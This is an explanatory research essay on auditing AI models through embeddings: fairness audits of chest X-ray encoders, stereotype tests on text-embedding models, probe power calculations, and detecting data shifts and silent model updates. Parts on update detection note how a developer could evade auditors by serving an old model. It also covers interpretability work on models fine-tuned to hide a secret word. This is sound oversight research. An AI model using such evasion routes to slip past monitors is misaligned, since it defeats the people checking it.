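The feature tests showed that the distribution of embeddings differed between groups, but they could not show which group would be worse off, or on which disease. Performance for Black patients was worse than average on pleural effusion, but on "no finding" the linear classifier, using the same embeddings, had an AUC of 0.87 for Black patients and 0.85 for White and Asian patients. White and Asian patients' features differed significantly on three of the four components, yet their AUCs on "no finding" were nearly identical.

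Unequal performance appeared only in the classifiers' results, which don't show what caused it. Glocker and colleagues conclude that biases in the model "led to substantial performance disparities", which goes further than their evidence. They found that both features and performance differed between groups, but didn't test whether removing the differences in features would reduce the differences in performance.

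The baseline is also an imperfect comparison. All its weights were trained on CheXpert, the dataset on which the auditors tested both models. CXR Foundation's encoder stayed frozen, and only the classifier on top was trained on CheXpert. Google had trained the encoder on more than 800,000 X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. A difference between the two models could therefore come from the freezing, the training data or the design of the network. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that freezing may explain part of it.

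This objection weakens the claim that CXR Foundation is worse than a conventional model. It affects the finding of unequal performance much less, because the auditors compared each group's results with the same classifier's average. Freezing the model was also the only option the interface allowed, so they tested the product as customers could use it.

A fairer comparison would freeze every encoder. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) does this on MIMIC, another American dataset. It compares linear models trained on Google's embeddings, on embeddings from CheSS (trained on 4.8 million South Korean X-rays without disease labels), and on the last-layer features of a DenseNet-121 disease classifier.

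| AUC for predicting | CXR Foundation | CheSS | Disease classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.979 | 0.945 | 0.832 |
| Whether the patient is Black | 0.871 | 0.768 | 0.652 |
| Disease labels, on average | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.679 |

Both general-purpose encoders reveal more about sex and race than the disease classifier does. CXR Foundation reveals the most, but it is also the best at identifying disease. An encoder that keeps more information about an X-ray for unknown future uses will probably also keep more about the patient, so some of the contrast Glocker and colleagues found would be expected with any general-purpose encoder.

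### Removing sex, race and age from the embeddings

Weber and colleagues also tried to remove the protected attributes. With sex alone, their method amounts to subtracting the women's average embedding from each woman's and the men's average from each man's. With several attributes, it predicts every number in the embedding from age, sex and race by linear regression and keeps only the part that the regression can't predict:

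E′ = E − X(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE

E is a table with one row per X-ray and one column per number in the embedding (1,376 columns for CXR Foundation). X holds the patients' attributes.

After this step, the AUC for predicting sex from CXR Foundation's embeddings fell from 0.979 to 0.507, while the average AUC for disease fell only from 0.789 to 0.778. The sex result is less informative than the disease result, because Weber and colleagues corrected the test embeddings using the test patients' own attributes. That leaves almost no linear relationship for a linear probe to find, whatever the embeddings contain. A nonlinear probe might still recover sex.

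To use the method, a hospital would also need to know the age, sex and race of every new patient. Weber and colleagues suggest correcting the weights of the disease classifier instead, which requires those details only for the patients in the training data.

Removing the attributes narrowed most of the performance gaps but didn't close them. With CheSS embeddings, one group's shortfall on pleural effusion fell from 12.5% to 7.8%. The MIMIC test set has only 257 patients, of whom 45 are Black and 7 are Asian, so the size of any one gap is very uncertain.

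As further evidence of bias, Weber and colleagues report that a classifier using Google's embeddings gave Black patients half the predicted odds of pleural effusion that it gave White patients of the same age and sex. But they didn't account for who actually had the condition. In CheXpert, 33% of Black patients' X-rays are labeled with pleural effusion, compared with 41% of White patients', so the odds are about 28% lower for Black patients. An accurate classifier would reproduce a difference like that, so an auditor has to compare errors to show unfairness, as Glocker and colleagues did.

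Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a related linear method to remove information about sex, race and age from the embeddings of 15,000 CheXpert patients, then repeated their audit. Differences between age groups in underdiagnosis (the rate at which a classifier calls sick patients healthy) became smaller, so the removed information had contributed to them.

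An auditor with access only to embeddings normally can't run experiments like this one. These auditors could because g, the part after the embedding, is a classifier that they trained and can run on any vector. The results therefore describe the auditors' own classifiers, and a hospital with different training data or another threshold could get different gaps between groups.

### Open weights and later audits

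Google doesn't seem to have published a reply to the audit. Glocker and colleagues complained that customers could not retrain the encoder, which prevented some methods of reducing bias. On 25 November 2024, Google announced that it would open its medical image models for X-rays, skin and pathology (Healthcare Brew, 2024). Google Research's *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models* explains that developers can download the models, run them on their own computers and fine-tune them. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024) describes these open weights alongside the older research interfaces.

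The open version may not be the network that Glocker and colleagues examined. Google now lists CXR Foundation among its legacy models and describes it as EfficientNet-L2, an image network, plus BERT, a language model. Weber and colleagues describe the version behind the interface as EfficientNet-L2 alone, so an audit of the open version might not confirm or overturn the original findings. Google also warns in its current documentation that the model may not generalise to other sources of data and that users need to validate it for each task.

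Audits of other encoders in 2025 and 2026 give little support to the idea that a model treats a group worse when it encodes that group more strongly. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports both the strength of encoding and the difference in treatment for a chest X-ray network. The last column is the gap in AUPRC, a measure of accuracy suited to rare diseases.

| Attribute | AUC for predicting it from embeddings | Performance gap, in points |
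|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| Age | 0.82 | 4.1 |
| Race | 0.77 | 8.7 |

The network encoded sex most clearly, but the gap was smallest for sex. An auditor who had ranked the risks for the three attributes by probe accuracy would have got the order exactly backwards, though three attributes are too few to establish a trend.

In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley, Glocker and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship between encoded race and performance gaps within one model. They froze Rad-DINO, another X-ray encoder, and trained classifiers for eight labels on different sets of its layers, using more than 330,000 images. Features from layers 2 to 5 predicted race with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88, and features from layers 9 to 12 reached about 0.95. Yet classifiers trained on the early layers, which encoded race most weakly,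 had some of the largest performance gaps. The gaps also varied by disease, and the team concludes that auditors must measure fairness directly for each task. The study used a single dataset and measured performance only by AUC, which can miss disparities at a particular threshold, such as the one for women in the CXR Foundation audit.

One reason for the mismatch is that a classifier gains nothing from using an attribute that doesn't help with its task. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each attribute on how well a model can detect it in the data and how much it reveals about the correct answer. In a set of 25,331 images of skin lesions, skin colour scored 0.424 for detectability but 0.000 for usefulness in telling malignant lesions from benign ones. The year of the photograph scored 0.862 for detectability and 0.052 for usefulness,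 so a classifier was more likely to use it as a shortcut.

An auditor with embeddings and disease labels could run both checks. Even if the usefulness score is low, performance may differ between groups, because a group may be rare in the training data or have images that are harder to read.

### Association tests on text-embedding models

Auditors usually test commercial text-embedding models for stereotypes. The basic method asks whether the vector for "nurse" is closer to "woman" or to "man":

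score(word) = average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words

*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared 58 occupations with "woman" and "man", and with "girl" and "boy", in nine models, including ones from OpenAI, Cohere, Amazon and Voyage AI. Many of the models placed "nurse" and "homemaker" closer to the female words and "manager", "boss" and "captain" closer to the male ones.

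Other results were erratic. Cohere's model placed "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" closer to "girl" than to "boy", but closer to "man" than to "woman". An auditor who had tested only one of these pairs would have reported a clear bias in one direction. In Meta's Llama-2-70b, all the occupations were closer to the female words, and "construction worker" was among the closest. The Chinese-language version of a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence strongly associated "sheriff" with women, but the test words were English.

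The Llama result probably says more about the word "woman" than about construction workers. If one vector happens to lie closer to everything, every score shifts in the same direction. The Word Embedding Association Test, introduced in 2017, avoids this by comparing two sets of occupations:

effect = (average score of set 1 − average score of set 2) / standard deviation of all scores

Suppose "nurse" has a similarity of 0.40 to "woman" and 0.30 to "man", while "engineer" has a similarity of 0.25 to "woman" and 0.30 to "man". Subtracting the similarity to "man" from the similarity to "woman" gives "nurse" a score of 0.10 and "engineer" a score of −0.05, a difference of 0.15. If every similarity to "woman" were 0.10 higher, the scores would be 0.20 and 0.05. Both occupations would then be closer to "woman" than to "man", but the difference between their scores would still be 0.15.

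Dividing by the standard deviation matters when comparing companies' models because raw scores from two models are not on a common scale. If all of a model's similarities lie between 0.7 and 0.9, its differences will be small however strongly it stereotypes. Rakivnenko and colleagues conclude that Amazon's model is more sharply biased at the extremes than the model from AI21, an Israeli company. The occupation most associated with women scored about 0.15 in Amazon's model and 0.035 in AI21's, but these are raw scores, so the gap may reflect a difference in scale.

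These scores still fall short of what the X-ray audits measured. Because the vectors are the product, an auditor could reproduce a typical use here too. For a recruitment search, they could embed pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's, rank them against a job advertisement, and count how often the woman's CV ranks lower. This would show whether a search built this way treats men and women unequally, which a similarity between "manager" and "man" does not show.

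### Text generators

With a chatbot, the auditor can't rebuild the rest of the system, and the chatbot may even need different embeddings for different groups to serve them well. The correct French translation of "I'm tired" depends on whether the speaker is a man (*fatigué*) or a woman (*fatiguée*). If the chatbot's embeddings for the two were identical, it would get one of the translations wrong.

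Bias scores from embeddings have a poor record of predicting what language systems do. Hai and Li cite several critical papers on this, including Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021). They also cite work that found that linear methods of removing bias can hide it instead.

Hai and Li suggest that the relationship is weak because tests on embeddings usually use sentences that all mention a demographic group, while most sentences in real use mention none. The scores may also measure information that the model's later layers don't use, as discussed earlier.

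Their own experiments found strong associations that reveal nothing about treatment. They trained probes to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women, then applied them to gender-neutral sentences about 16 professions. The probes separated male-dominated professions from female-dominated ones with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.87 in six language models. So the models represent something like "nurses are usually women". That is true of employment, and a model could encode it and still give male and female nurses the same advice.

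Probes trained directly on the professions scored a perfect 1.000, but this is weaker evidence. Hai and Li kept each combination of profession and sentence pattern on one side of the train-test split, but the same profession could apparently appear on both sides, so a probe could have memorised the label for each of the 16 professions.

An auditor needs a text generator's outputs to find unequal treatment. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses the term "bias probe" for a comparison of outputs across groups that doesn't involve embeddings.

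### How much text a bias probe needs

An auditor may also train a probe for gender and find nothing. This is good news only if the probe could have detected gender had the embeddings encoded it. Hai and Li developed a theory of when a probe can do this.

They assume that a share α of the texts in an audit contain a marker of the group, such as "she" or "Muslim". The embeddings of marked texts form two clouds, one for each group, with the same bell-shaped spread. The distance between the centres is s, measured in standard deviations. Unmarked texts form a third cloud halfway between them and carry no information about the group. The best AUC that any probe can reach is then

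AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The formula follows from the definition of AUC as the probability that the probe correctly ranks two texts, one drawn at random from each group. With probability α², both texts are marked, their centres are s apart, and the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). With probability 2α(1 − α), only one is marked and the centres are s/2 apart. With probability (1 − α)², neither is marked and the probe is right half the time.

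Take s = 8 and α = 0.3. The two values of Φ are almost exactly 1 and about 0.998, so

AUC = 0.09 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75

The two groups are almost as far apart as they can be, yet even a perfect probe gets only 0.75, because 49% of the pairs contain nothing to detect. A more complex probe can't exceed this limit. In Hai and Li's tests on real models with 300 texts, small neural networks and another nonlinear method usually did worse than linear probes.

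The formula fits real models fairly well. Hai and Li tested gender, race, religion and age in six language models, the largest with 7 billion weights, and estimated that s was between 8 and 40. With 30% of texts marked, the formula predicted a maximum of about 0.75 in all 24 cases, and the probes reached 0.67 to 0.73.

A second limit is that the measured AUC varies by chance around 0.5 even if the embeddings contain no group information. For n test texts split equally between the groups, its standard deviation is then approximately 1/√(3n), which is 0.058 for 100 texts. An auditor who accepts a 5% false alarm rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real signal needs the true AUC to exceed 0.5 by about 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations, so it must be at least 0.644 with 100 texts.

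Hai and Li give a convenient approximation for the smallest share of marked texts that an audit can detect:

α* ≈ 2.05 × 2.49 / (s√n)

For s = 8 and n = 100, the approximation gives a minimum share of about 6%. This is too low, because the approximation holds only when the groups are close together. Under the approximation, the AUC keeps rising in proportion to s, but further separation adds nothing once a probe ranks nearly every marked text correctly. With s = 8 and an AUC of 0.644, the full formula gives a minimum share of about 16%. At 6%, the audit would detect the signal only about a quarter of the time. Hai and Li note that the limit no longer depends on s above a separation of about 6.

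The table shows how many test texts an audit needs under the full formula when s = 8, again with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

| Share of texts marked | Best possible AUC | Test texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | about 32 |
| 10% | 0.59 | about 230 |
| 5% | 0.55 | about 875 |
| 1% | 0.51 | about 21,000 |

These are minimum numbers, because they assume a perfect probe and leave out the texts needed to train it. Cross-validation, in which the auditor trains and tests on different parts of the same texts in turn, makes the AUC more variable, so Hai and Li recommend roughly doubling the number of texts. If the auditor has only 100 texts, the added variability would raise the smallest detectable share from 16% to about 23%.

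So if an auditor tests 100 realistic texts, of which 10% mention a group, and gets an AUC of 0.52, they can conclude almost nothing about the model. Hai and Li recommend reporting that such an audit was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. A developer who released only the last layer would also make a null result more likely. In the two models where Hai and Li probed every layer, the last layer was never the best for realistic text, and the best layer's AUC was between 0.9 and 6 points higher.

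Putting a marker in every text solved the problem of power, but the probes then scored 1.000 in all 24 cases, even though the estimated separation s varied almost fivefold. Any model whose embeddings distinguish "he" from "she" will get this score, so the score can't rank models or show that one is unfair. The separation does differ between models, but it also depends on how the auditor words the sentences. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their templates, s roughly halved in most cases, and for gender in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

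Unmarked texts can also mislead in the other direction. If women wrote most of the texts in a set about nurses, a probe can score well by detecting the profession. Hai and Li simulated this by making the labels of unmarked texts agree with occupational stereotypes 75% of the time. The AUC then stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 even when very few texts were marked.

Small samples also limit audits of a model's outputs. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) examined a public classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, with only 500 X-rays labelled by radiologists. Adding information from 64,740 unlabelled X-rays cut the variance of the estimated gap between women's and men's detection rates by 61%. The estimated gap remained similar, but the greater precision pointed to a possible violation of equal treatment.

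## Can embeddings show that the data or the model has changed?

An audit describes a model on the day of the test, running on the data the auditor had. Later, a hospital may buy a new scanner, which changes the data, or a developer may retrain a chatbot without changing its name. Embeddings can help an auditor notice both kinds of change. To check the data, the auditor runs old and new inputs through the same model and compares the embeddings. To check the model, the auditor submits the same inputs again months later and compares the new embeddings with the original ones.

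### Prevalence shift and covariate shift

Let X stand for an image and Y for its correct label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". In a prevalence shift, P(Y) changes because the disease becomes more or less common, but P(X|Y) stays fixed because sick patients' images look the same as before, and so do healthy patients' images. In a covariate shift, the mix of images, P(X), changes, perhaps because of a new scanner or because more of the patients are women, but P(Y|X) stays fixed because any given image would still get the same label.

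*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner. The two need different remedies. If only prevalence has changed, a hospital can often recalibrate the model's outputs, but doing the same after a change of scanner could make the predictions much worse. The paper defines both kinds of change with P(Y|X) fixed, but its correction for prevalence works only if P(X|Y) is fixed.

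### Comparing two sets of embeddings

A common measure of the distance between two sets of embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a similarity function, the kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ)

Roschewitz and colleagues set σ to the median distance between all the samples. For m old embeddings z and n new embeddings z′, the estimate is then

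MMD² = Σk(zᵢ, zⱼ)/(m² − m) + Σk(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ)/(n² − n) − 2Σk(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)/(mn)

where the first two sums leave out each vector's similarity to itself. In words, it is the average similarity among the old embeddings, plus the average among the new ones, minus twice the average between old and new.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, the old ones are 0 and 1, and the new ones are 2 and 3. The median distance is 1.5. The similarity is 0.717 within each set and 0.323 on average between them, so MMD² is 0.717 + 0.717 − 2 × 0.323, or about 0.79.

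A permutation test shows whether 0.79 is large. The auditor pools the four numbers, splits them into two pairs in every possible way, and recalculates MMD² each time. The other two splits give −0.57 and −0.21. The real split gives the largest value, but with only three splits that would happen a third of the time by chance. With four embeddings in each set there are 35 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. With hundreds of embeddings, the auditor tries a random sample of the splits instead of all of them.

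This test doesn't produce extra false alarms if the developer has stretched some of the embedding's coordinates, because the stretching affects old and new inputs alike. But the stretching can hide a real change in another coordinate if the stretched coordinates vary much more than that coordinate changed.

### Detect, estimate, resample, retest

Roschewitz and colleagues combine MMD on embeddings with a comparison of the model's outputs. Their procedure has four steps.

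1. Compare the old and new embeddings using MMD. Also compare the model's predicted probabilities for each class using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and correct for the number of tests. If nothing is significant, stop.
2. Estimate how common the disease is in the new data, using the model's outputs.
3. Resample the old data so that the disease is equally common there.
4. Compare the embeddings again. If the difference has gone, the cause was prevalence. If it remains, there is a covariate shift. In that case, compare the outputs again too. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, prevalence changed as well.

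The second step is possible without labels for the new patients. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it, and it flags 31% of the new patients. If only the prevalence p has changed, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31, so p is 30%. Roschewitz and colleagues use a more refined method that works with predicted probabilities.

They tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created each shift by drawing test sets with a different share of sick patients, women, or images from a given scanner or source, and repeated each experiment 200 times.

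Comparing outputs and comparing embeddings detected different changes. With 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs detected only 25% of scanner shifts, while comparing embeddings detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights. On chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected less than 5% of shifts in the share of women, no better than the false alarm rate of around 5%. A pneumonia classifier can give men and women a similar range of scores, so a change in the share of women barely changes the overall range.

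Outputs detected prevalence shifts better than embeddings, which detected fewer than half of them on average even with 1,000 test images. With the same number of images, using both together detected more than 80% of shifts of nearly every kind. The full procedure also correctly identified the type of shift in 95% of the prevalence cases and 85% of the mixed ones.

### Which encoder, and which diagnoses need outputs

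The embeddings in these results mostly came from encoders other than the audited classifier. The best encoders were self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabeled images. With 250 test X-rays, they detected 85% of the shifts in the share of women, and with 1,000 they detected all of them. The classifier's own encoder did worse. In one dataset, it missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% even with large test sets.

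Roschewitz and colleagues explain that training a network to detect pneumonia skews its features towards pneumonia. Probes can often still predict sex from such features, as the audits of X-ray encoders showed. But MMD doesn't use labels to find that information, and here it was applied to only the first 32 principal components. An auditor could instead train a classifier to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. Roschewitz and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on retinal images in which this method was more sensitive than MMD, but they left it out of their study because it requires training a new classifier for each batch of data.

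One of the best encoders was trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, and it sometimes did better than encoders trained on medical images. An auditor who has the patients' images can therefore use a free encoder and doesn't need the audited model's embeddings, which weakens the case for embedding access for monitoring data. Those embeddings matter more if the hospital can't share the images.

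An auditor with embeddings alone can detect many covariate shifts, but can't complete the procedure as designed, because estimating the new prevalence and distinguishing a covariate shift from a mixed one both require outputs. The old images already have labels, because the resampling step needs them, so the auditor might be able to train a substitute classifier on those images' embeddings and use its outputs instead. Roschewitz and colleagues didn't test this.

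Even with the full procedure, the auditor needs records of both the scanner and the patients to tell which of them a covariate shift comes from. A detected shift also doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. The auditor needs correct labels for some of the new images to check that.

### Groups missing from the training data

The data may also have been unrepresentative from the start, with too few people from some group. In *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) look for this using only a model's outputs.

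Suppose an auditor suspects that a model for predicting income was trained mostly on data about men. The auditor trains a stand-in model on equal numbers of men and women, then trains a small classifier to guess, from the accuracy of a batch of answers, whether the batch came from the audited model or the stand-in. If the classifier is much better at telling the two models apart on men than on women, the audited model's training data was probably unbalanced. The method works because models tend to be more accurate on inputs close to their training examples. To learn how large a difference could arise by chance, the auditor repeats the comparison with pairs of balanced models.

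The table shows the AUC for detecting an unbalanced training set when the correct share for each group would have been 50%.

| Group's share of the training data | Asian patients, warfarin dosing | Women, income prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The method detects when a group is nearly absent from the training data but misses milder imbalances. Juarez and colleagues argue that it works better than checking whether the model is less accurate for one group. It clearly did on the income data, where the accuracy check had an AUC of only 0.61 even with no women in the training data. But on one of their two face datasets, the accuracy check scored 0.996 and their method 0.797.

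The auditor also needs to know the learning algorithm, have data from the right population, and be able to train comparable models. That is feasible for an income predictor but not for a large chatbot.

### Silent updates

Developers often change a model after publishing its safety tests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact version it tested, and even its reports include some results from other internal versions. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report. DeepSeek, for example, served ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months.

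Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring developers to update their documentation when a model's behaviour on a large set of prompts drifts past some threshold. One sign of drift they suggest is a change in the distribution of embeddings for fixed prompts.

An auditor can save a few embeddings on the day of the audit and request them again later to check for changes. A difference does not by itself prove that the data or the model has changed, because computers round, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

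In a commercial service, the order in which a computer adds numbers can depend on the type of chip and on which other users' requests it is processing at the same moment. Identical requests can therefore return slightly different numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model given the same input 1,000 times produced 80 different replies, even though it was set to always pick the most likely token. An auditor has to send each input repeatedly, both before and after a suspected change, and test whether the two sets of results differ by more than this noise.

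### Detecting an update from outputs

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies MMD to ordinary replies, using a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies contain the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. When a model had been fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even if the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

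In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies with a different distribution from those generated by Meta's published weights.

Log probabilities reveal smaller changes. These are the logarithms of the probabilities from which a model draws its next token, and some services return them for the likeliest few tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. They repeat this, average the results for each token, and calculate

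S = average over tokens of |mean before − mean after|

If three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.40 and −2.90 before and −0.56, −1.36 and −2.95 after, S would be (0.06 + 0.04 + 0.05)/3 = 0.05. A permutation test then measures how often S is at least this large when the requests are shuffled between "before" and "after".

To compare methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. The costs below are for testing one service every hour for a year, at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

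| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test on replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The small margin over the algebra questions could be chance, but the difference in cost is real. Log probabilities could also reveal a single step of fine-tuning, or the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. Every method had more trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and makes much smaller changes. In a small Qwen model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step.

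Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to share details, so the true number of updates is unknown.

Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It searches for short prompts for which the two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. When the model is set to pick the likeliest token, numerical noise makes it return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so the model returns the same token every time.

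This method reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. In one of these cases, Together AI's public changelog confirms that the provider had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

### Detecting an update from embeddings

Embeddings should be at least as sensitive, since a vector contains thousands of numbers where a log probability request returns at most 20. The closest measured test comes from Karvonen and colleagues. In their method, the provider multiplies each token's embedding a by a random matrix P to compress it, and sends the result. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model computes its own embedding â for the same text and measures the distance

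d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Using the same P on both sides roughly preserves the distances between embeddings, so a large d means the two models computed different things.

This method detected quantization to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 from only two tokens. A related method that compared the chosen tokens needed about 300 tokens for the same result, because a slightly altered model still picks the same token more than 95% of the time and each match gives almost no evidence of a change. The embeddings, however, differ slightly at every position. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect; for one model, Karvonen and colleagues needed 16 to 20 to detect reduced precision in the memory the model keeps of earlier tokens.

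Unlike their verifier, an auditor with only embedding access doesn't have the weights, but can send the same inputs every time and use the embeddings saved at the time of the audit as the reference. These take little storage. According to *TOPLOC* (2025), a final-layer embedding from Llama-3.1-8B takes up 8,192 bytes, so saving one vector per request for 100 prompts sent ten times each would need about 8 megabytes. The saved embeddings have to include the normal noise, so the auditor should collect them at different times of day over several days.

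This test would miss some updates. If the auditor receives embeddings from layer 24 of 40 and the developer retrains only the later layers, the embeddings stay the same. Log probabilities would probably change, because they come from the end of the model. The developer can also change the instructions it places before every conversation. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with modified instructions three times, which the company blamed on rogue employees and a bad update. An auditor whose text reached the model without those instructions would have missed all three changes.

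A dishonest developer could also keep the old model running just to answer the auditor's embedding requests, so matching embeddings don't prove that the public is using the same model.

In other cases the embeddings change but the model's behaviour hardly does. The harmless rotations described earlier would set off an alarm, and a new chip or a software update can too. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that small numerical deviations are enough to identify the system a model is running on. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats such variation as noise that an outside test must tolerate, and describes the result of any such test as probabilistic evidence.

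Chauvin and colleagues, by contrast, argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, including infrastructure changes, which their log probability test can't distinguish from changes to the model. Their argument has some merit, since in 2025 an infrastructure bug at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

When a company sells embeddings as its product, any change in the vectors changes what customers get. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) compares two versions of the same embedding model by checking which ten documents each places nearest to a query. The versions shared only 48% to 64% of these documents after a minor training update, and none after a change of architecture in another model family. A customer who mixed old and new vectors in one search engine would get poor results,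 so even a simple test on saved embeddings would be useful here.

For chatbots, the case for embeddings is weaker. They probably let auditors detect changes faster, but the tests on outputs already detect very small updates and cost at most a few dollars a year. Embeddings are more useful once the auditor knows the model has changed and wants to know how.

### Reading what a model was trained on

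Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, using text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They call the method the Activation Difference Lens. It starts by running 10,000 ordinary texts through both models and taking the embeddings of the first five tokens from the middle layer. For each of the five positions j, the difference is

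δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

Suppose two texts have embeddings (2, 1) and (0, 3) in the original model, and (2.1, 1.9) and (−0.1, 4.1) in the fine-tuned one. The differences are (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.1, 1.1), which average (0, 1). Averaging cancels the changes specific to each text and leaves the shift they share, which is along the second coordinate.

To find out what the push means, Minder and colleagues use three methods:

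- The Logit Lens multiplies δ by the model's output matrix, the table that turns the last embedding into a score for each token, after applying the final normalisation. The highest-scoring tokens hint at a topic.
- Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ into the model while it processes a prompt that asks it to repeat words, then records which token it predicts next.
- Steering adds a multiple of δ to every position while the model writes a reply.

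One of the models had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Its Patchscope results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six played a game of hiding a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had trained on. Another AI model, which was given the answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5.

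| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The three analyses, no chat | 82% | 24% |
| The three analyses and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The gain over chat is large, but a grade of 2 requires little. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent only had to identify the topic. To get a higher grade, it needed specific claims, such as the instruction to bake cakes at 450 degrees. Chat alone was enough for most of the models with a secret word, because they openly said they were playing a game.

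The auditor may not need the version from just before the update. For five sets of false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues also subtracted the embeddings of the base model, which had no chat training. The agent did about as well, although the difference now included the effects of all the chat training.

### Which steps embedding access permits

An auditor with embedding access can calculate δ if the developer supplies the same layer both times and the auditor has saved the old embeddings or can still request them. The new model must also be a fine-tuned version of the old one. If the developer trained it from scratch, its coordinates would have no fixed relation to the old ones, and subtracting one set from the other would be meaningless.

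None of the three ways of interpreting δ is possible with embeddings alone. The Logit Lens requires the output matrix and the final normalisation. An auditor who also receives token probabilities and last-layer embeddings could in principle estimate both by regression, as explained earlier, and apply them to the middle-layer difference. But Minder and colleagues got weaker results from the Logit Lens than from Patchscope. Patchscope and steering both require changing the embeddings while the model runs, which an auditor who can only read them cannot do. The 91% figure therefore applies only to an auditor with much more access to the model.

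With embeddings alone, the auditor could compare δ with concept directions. They would collect texts about cats, finance, medicine and many other topics, compute a difference of means for each topic in the original model, and see which direction is closest to δ. This should work best when the auditor already suspects a topic, because the comparison can't identify one they didn't include. Minder and colleagues didn't try this, so its success rate is unknown.

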